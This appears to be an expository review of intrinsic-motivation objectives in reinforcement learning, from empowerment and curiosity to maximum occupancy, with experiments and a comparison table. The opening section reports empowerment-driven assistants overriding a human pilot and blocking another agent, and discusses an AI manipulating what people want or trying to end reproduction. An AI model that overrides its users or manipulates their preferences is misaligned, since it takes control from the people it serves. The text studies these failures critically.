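Some researchers want to build AI systems that increase people's empowerment instead of their own. Cannell argues that this could avoid much of the difficulty of teaching a machine human values. Reproduction comes decades after birth, too late for a brain to plan every action around it, but nearly any distant goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, health, wealth and influence. Cannell therefore thinks evolution gave people motives that approximate empowerment, including curiosity, ambition and a taste for fun, with sexual attraction as the main exception. An AI that expanded people's options and let them choose would not need a detailed account of what each person wants.

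Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques tested a related idea in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021). Their assistant did not know another agent's goal and tried to increase the number of states that agent could reach. In a small grid world, it opened a door for the other agent. If it looked far enough ahead, it also stood aside to let the agent enter a tunnel with a reward at the end. If it didn't, it blocked the entrance, because the agent could reach fewer states from inside the tunnel.

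Du, Tiomkin and colleagues reported a similar failure in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). A computer copilot shared the controls of a simulated lunar lander and received rewards for the task and for the pilot's empowerment. When the empowerment reward was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a lander can move in many more directions in the air than on the ground.

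A pilot who lands, like a salmon that spawns, uses up options for the sake of something else. People do the same when they spend their savings, have a child or keep a promise. Cannell rightly replies that a longer horizon would solve the lander's problem, since a craft that runs out of fuel crashes and a pilot who lands safely can do much more afterwards. But an assistant with a very long horizon would also prefer that people invest their money and never enjoy it. Cannell accepts that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, and suggests that AI systems learn the short-term part from people directly.

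Critics also object that control over more outcomes is not always worth having. If a machine scrambled a person's movements and used the result to select one of billions of futures, the person's actions would determine the future, but they would have no idea how to bring about a good one. If the calculation accounted for this ignorance, the machine would add little to the person's empowerment. But the calculation would still count the ability to destroy a city with a known keystroke as an additional option, even though most people would not want it.

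Manipulation is harder to rule out. If the AI counts everything a person could physically do, then changing what the person wants has no effect on their empowerment, so nothing in the objective discourages it. This count would also absurdly credit almost anyone with control of a stranger's fortune, because they could physically type the password even though they don't know it. Cannell therefore suggests counting only the outcomes a person is likely or able to reach. But if likelihood matters, the AI can raise people's empowerment scores by making them more eager for power. He doubts it would do this, because a very capable AI could produce wealth for people more efficiently than it could change what they want.

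An AI that serves more than one person also has to decide how to combine their options. Adding up their empowerment in bits counts doubling a prisoner's options the same as doubling a billionaire's. It also counts the power to injure someone as an option for the attacker, and counts the injury only to the extent that it reduces the victim's own options. The result also depends on who is included. Cannell concedes that an AI serving a fixed group of people might try to end reproduction, since raising children uses resources that could give the group more options.

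## Curiosity, surprise and other intrinsic objectives

Empowerment rewards an agent for having control over what it will sense. Researchers have also proposed rewarding agents for encountering things they can't predict, for learning, for avoiding surprise, or for keeping their future behaviour varied.

To compare them, suppose an agent can spend its time in any of three rooms. In the first, a screen shows one of 16 patterns at random at every step. The second has a puzzle with four buttons and four lamps. Each button always lights its own lamp, but the agent doesn't know which button lights which lamp. The third room is empty and never changes.

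### Prediction error

One way to make an agent curious is to reward it when its predictions fail. The agent learns a model that predicts the next observation from the present one and the action it takes. Its reward, in bits, is

r = −log₂ p(next observation | present observation, action)

where p is the probability the model gave to what then happened. This could help a young vole get to know its surroundings before it needs food or a hiding place.

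At first, all four lamps seem equally likely, so each button press earns 2 bits. Once the agent knows the buttons, a press earns nothing. The screen earns 4 bits at every step, because the agent can never learn to predict it. The agent therefore ends up watching the screen. Researchers call this the noisy television problem.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 48 Atari games with prediction error as the only reward. The agents received neither the score nor a signal that the game had ended. With the better of the two main versions of the reward, the agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the games. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels.

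These agents also tended to avoid dying, but only because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict, whereas an animal's death is permanent. Designers also often arrange games so that progress leads to novelty. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than random play.

Curiosity can lead an agent to hurt itself. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) placed a simulated humanoid robot near the edge of a cliff. Agents that sought novelty or prediction error learned to jump off, because falling produced many unfamiliar states.

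Burda and colleagues also built the noisy television into a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents took much longer to learn to reach the goal, though some still managed it in long runs. As an easy workaround, Belikov suggests predicting only the features of an observation that help identify the agent's own action. But the television also slowed down a version that already used such features. They probably didn't help because the agent's own action changed the channel.

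### Novelty counts

A simpler reward depends on how often the agent has been in a state before:

r = 1 / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This could help an animal find new feeding places when the old ones run out, much as the reward for neglected actions kept the simulated bird checking every corridor.

If we count only what the agent sees, the empty room is a single state, and its reward falls to 0.1 after 100 steps. The same drop takes about 400 presses with four lamps and about 1,600 steps with the screen's 16 patterns. The agent therefore favours the screen, although the reward for watching it still fades. If the screen had so many pixels that no pattern ever repeated, the reward would not fade. A designer can prevent this by treating all patterns as the same state, but must know in advance that the differences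 between them don't matter.

Visit counts also ignore danger. An unfamiliar hedge and an unfamiliar hawk's nest earn the same reward.

### Learning progress

Learning progress rewards the agent for improving its predictions:

r = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

An animal has limited time to practise, and this reward directs it to things it can learn. In our example, the agent works on the puzzle, where its error for each button falls from 2 bits to 0. It ignores the screen once it has learned that all the patterns are equally likely. After it solves the puzzle, it gets no reward in any of the rooms.

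This only works if the agent measures its improvement on new observations. Suppose it sees a pattern on the screen and its model raises the probability of that pattern from 1/16 to 1/8. The model now fits that pattern 1 bit better, but it is no better at predicting the next one. The simple formula Belikov gives compares the two errors on the same observation, so it could count this as progress.

The reward also doesn't distinguish useful from useless knowledge. A vole could earn as much by learning the positions of pebbles as by learning the habits of hawks.

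### Information gain

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If a vole thinks there is an even chance that a hawk is in the oak, it earns 1 bit by looking and finding the hawk there. If the vole is already 99% sure that the oak is empty, it earns only about 0.01 bits by looking and finding it empty. This reward could help an animal decide when to check for food or danger.

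It also separates two reasons an observation might be hard to predict. The agent may not know enough about the world, or the observation may be random however much the agent knows. Only the first kind of uncertainty can produce information gain.

The agent may still watch the screen, depending on which beliefs count. If beliefs about the current pattern count, each new pattern earns 4 bits. Belikov gives the similar example of a fair die, where every throw earns about 2.6 bits because the agent learns which face is up. If only beliefs about fixed rules count, the agent prefers the puzzle, but the vole would then get no reward for finding out where the hawk is now.

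### Diversity of skills

An agent can also earn reward by learning to do many different things. In a method called Diversity Is All You Need, the agent receives a randomly chosen skill number z at the start of each episode. As in the empowerment estimates of Ji and colleagues, a network guesses the skill from the states the agent reaches. The main part of the reward is

r = log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z)

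where q is the probability the network gives to the correct skill and p is the probability of drawing it. With four equally likely skills and perfect guesses, the agent earns 2 bits. A young animal might use such a reward to practise many ways of moving before it has to escape from anything.

The screen is useless for this purpose because no skill can determine its pattern. The agent could earn 2 bits by learning to light each of the four lamps, but it could earn just as much by learning to stand in each corner of the empty room. Belikov describes an agent that starts at the centre of a circle and learns to move a short way in a different direction for each skill. The network can already distinguish these skills, so the agent would gain little reward by exploring the rest of the circle. The reward also doesn't teach the agent when to use its skills.

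### Minimising surprise

Berseth and colleagues reward agents for the opposite of curiosity. Their agent estimates how common each state has been so far in the current episode, and receives

r = log p(s)

where p(s) is the estimated probability of the state it has just reached. Familiar states earn the most. This could help an animal stay within the conditions its body can tolerate.

In the video game Tetris, blocks keep falling and the player loses if they pile up too high. After 3,000 rounds of training, agents that minimised surprise played without dying and did as well as agents trained on the game's own reward. Clearing rows kept the board in a familiar state. Curious agents instead built increasingly varied piles, and their scores fell during training.

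In our example, an agent that minimises surprise chooses the empty room or repeatedly presses one button in the puzzle room. Theories that explain animal behaviour as minimising surprise, such as the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, face a similar problem, known as the dark room objection. An animal that only wanted to avoid surprise could find a dark, quiet room and stay there until it starved.

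One reply is that the world rarely stays predictable. Even in the dark room, an agent would eventually be surprised by hunger. Berseth and colleagues accept that their method may produce trivial behaviour in a static world, but expect it to be useful where weather, enemies or other disturbances keep creating surprises. They give the example of a robot that builds a shelter, accepting some surprise now to have less later.

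That depends on what the animal is used to. Suppose a vole has been hungry on 90% of days. With natural logarithms, another hungry day gets a reward of −0.11 and a well-fed day gets −2.3, so staying hungry is rewarded more. The vole would have a reason to eat only if it looked far enough ahead to expect that being well fed would become familiar.

A second reply is to build in a preference for staying alive. Active inference, a theory of behaviour based on the free energy principle, gives the agent a target distribution that specifies which states it should expect or prefer. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, the target gives every state the same probability except having no energy, which gets a low one. This makes the agents avoid starvation, but someone has to supply the preference. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) prove in *Complex behavior from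 intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* that, in a world without randomness, an agent of this kind is equivalent to one that receives a reward of 1 for every step it is alive, so this reply turns surprise minimisation into a survival reward.

### Maximum occupancy of future paths

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose that agents try to keep their future behaviour as varied as possible. They call this the maximum occupancy principle. In its simplest form, the value of a state is the average discounted total of

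H(action) + β × H(next state)

where the first term is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and the second is the uncertainty about the next state once it has acted. The number β sets how much the agent values random outcomes. Empowerment subtracts this kind of uncertainty, whereas here it counts for nothing or adds to the reward.

As with empowerment, death has a value of 0 because a dead agent has no options, which gives the agent a reason to stay alive. Suppose one of an agent's five moves is always fatal, the other four leave it where it started, and β is 0. The best policy then chooses the fatal move about once in 18 steps with a discount factor of 0.5, and about once in a million steps with a discount factor of 0.9.

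Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in a simulation where a cat chased a mouse around an obstacle near some food. The mouse learned to lead the cat around the obstacle and then eat, going clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A second mouse, rewarded for each step it stayed alive, went clockwise up to 90% of the time. The researchers added enough random moves to the second mouse's behaviour that both mice lived equally long on average. The cat did not learn, but varied escape routes might help against a predator that does.

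*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* compares the two approaches on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. The agents had to go to a source to find out whether it had food. The most cautious active inference agents stayed near one source and lived longest. A more random active inference agent lived about as long as the maximum occupancy agent, but travelled between the sources only 3.8 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.3 for the maximum occupancy agent. The maximum occupancy agent explored when it had plenty of energy and went more directly to food when it had little.

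Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, treats both active inference and maximum occupancy as maximising entropy under constraints. The constraint that keeps the agent alive is explicit in active inference but implicit in maximum occupancy, where it arises because a dead agent has no options.

In the three rooms, suppose the agent can always move in four ways, which is worth 2 bits per step. The puzzle adds four buttons, which raises the total to 3 bits, and this reward does not fade once the agent has solved the puzzle. The screen adds 4β bits of random outcomes, so the agent prefers the puzzle if β is below 0.25 and the screen if β is above 0.25.

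A need for food can change this choice. In one experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, one room moved the agent at random. Agents with a positive β spent less time in that room when they looked further ahead, because they could not reliably reach food from it. Under this principle the designer does not have to list rewards, but the agent's behaviour still depends on the discount factor, β and the allowed actions.

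### Replacing or supplementing a task reward

Curiosity alone may achieve little in a more complicated world. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) tested agents without task rewards in Crafter, a survival game scored by how often an agent unlocks each achievement. After a million steps, an agent that sought information gain scored 2.1% and one that sought novelty 2.0%, compared with 1.6% for random actions. The curious agents occasionally made stone swords, so they learned something, but they were far from competent.

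Lidayan and colleagues also found that agents rewarded for entropy or information gain explored the game Crafter worse than human adults on every measure. An agent with a reward designed for the game outperformed these agents on most measures.

Curiosity can be much more useful when combined with a task reward. In the maze experiment by Burda and colleagues, before they added the television, an agent had to cross nine rooms to reach a goal. Agents never found the goal when that was the only place they were rewarded. When they were also rewarded for prediction error, they usually learned to reach it every time, because curiosity led them to the goal and the task reward then reinforced going back.

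Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used evolutionary algorithms to search for the best balance over the course of training. Agents solved two small grid tasks that involved keys and locked doors. They received the full task reward throughout, plus 0.003 times a weighted sum of three bonuses:

- agency, for any action that changed the agent's position, direction or what it carried
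- novelty, using the visit-count formula above
- reactivity, for being close to the goal

Four algorithms searched for weights that changed during training, and scored each candidate on the task reward alone. The best schedule from each algorithm then trained ten agents on each task:

| Reward | Average score, DoorKey | Average score, KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
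| Schedule from CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Schedule from xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Schedule from DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Schedule from L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Equal weights throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| Reactivity, then novelty, then agency | 0 | 0.628 |

All the evolved schedules began with novelty as the largest bonus, which makes sense if exploration is most useful before the agent has found the goal. But the gains over the task reward alone were smaller than the typical variation between runs, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did not test them for statistical significance. On KeyCorridor, no search improved on the best schedule in its first batch of candidates.

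The failures were much larger than the gains. One possible reason is that an agent keeps receiving rewards for agency and reactivity until the episode ends, and reaching the goal ends it. The agent could get both rewards by turning in place near the goal. Reactivity is also not really an intrinsic objective, since calculating it requires knowing where the goal is.

These results support using intrinsic objectives as a supplement to a task reward. They cannot show that these objectives could replace it, because the task reward was always present and also determined which schedules won. In animals, evolved rewards for food, warmth and sex can serve as the task reward.

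### Reproduction and relatives

None of these objectives rewards having young. Pups might interest a curious vole because they are new and unpredictable, but her interest would fade as she got used to them. A vole that minimised surprise might avoid having pups, since they would disrupt her routine.

Of these objectives, maximum occupancy comes closest to producing care for others. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent that could open or close a fence around a pet that moved at random. When β was 0, the fence was open about half the time. When β was 1, the agent left it open almost all the time, because the pet's movements made the next state less predictable. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism. But the agent would do the same for an inanimate object that moved in the same way, and it would have no reason to favor relatives over strangers.

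| Objective | Survival | Reproduction | Kin | Robustness to distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Helps only if death leads somewhere predictable | Brief interest in young | No preference | Poor; watches the screen |
| Novelty counts | Helps find new resources but ignores danger | Brief interest in young | No preference | Poor if noise keeps creating new states |
| Learning progress | Helps if what the agent learns is useful | Interest in young until they are predictable | No preference | Good against noise; still attracted to useless puzzles |
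| Information gain | Helps locate food and danger | No reward for births | No preference | Depends on which beliefs count |
| Skill diversity | Provides skills but no reason to use them well | No reward for births | No preference | Ignores the screen but accepts trivial skills |
| Surprise minimisation | Good in unstable worlds if danger is unfamiliar | May discourage having young | No preference | Ignores the screen but may choose the empty room |
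| Maximum occupancy | Good if the agent looks far enough ahead | No reward for births | May value others' movements, related or not | Good at low β; may watch the screen at high β |
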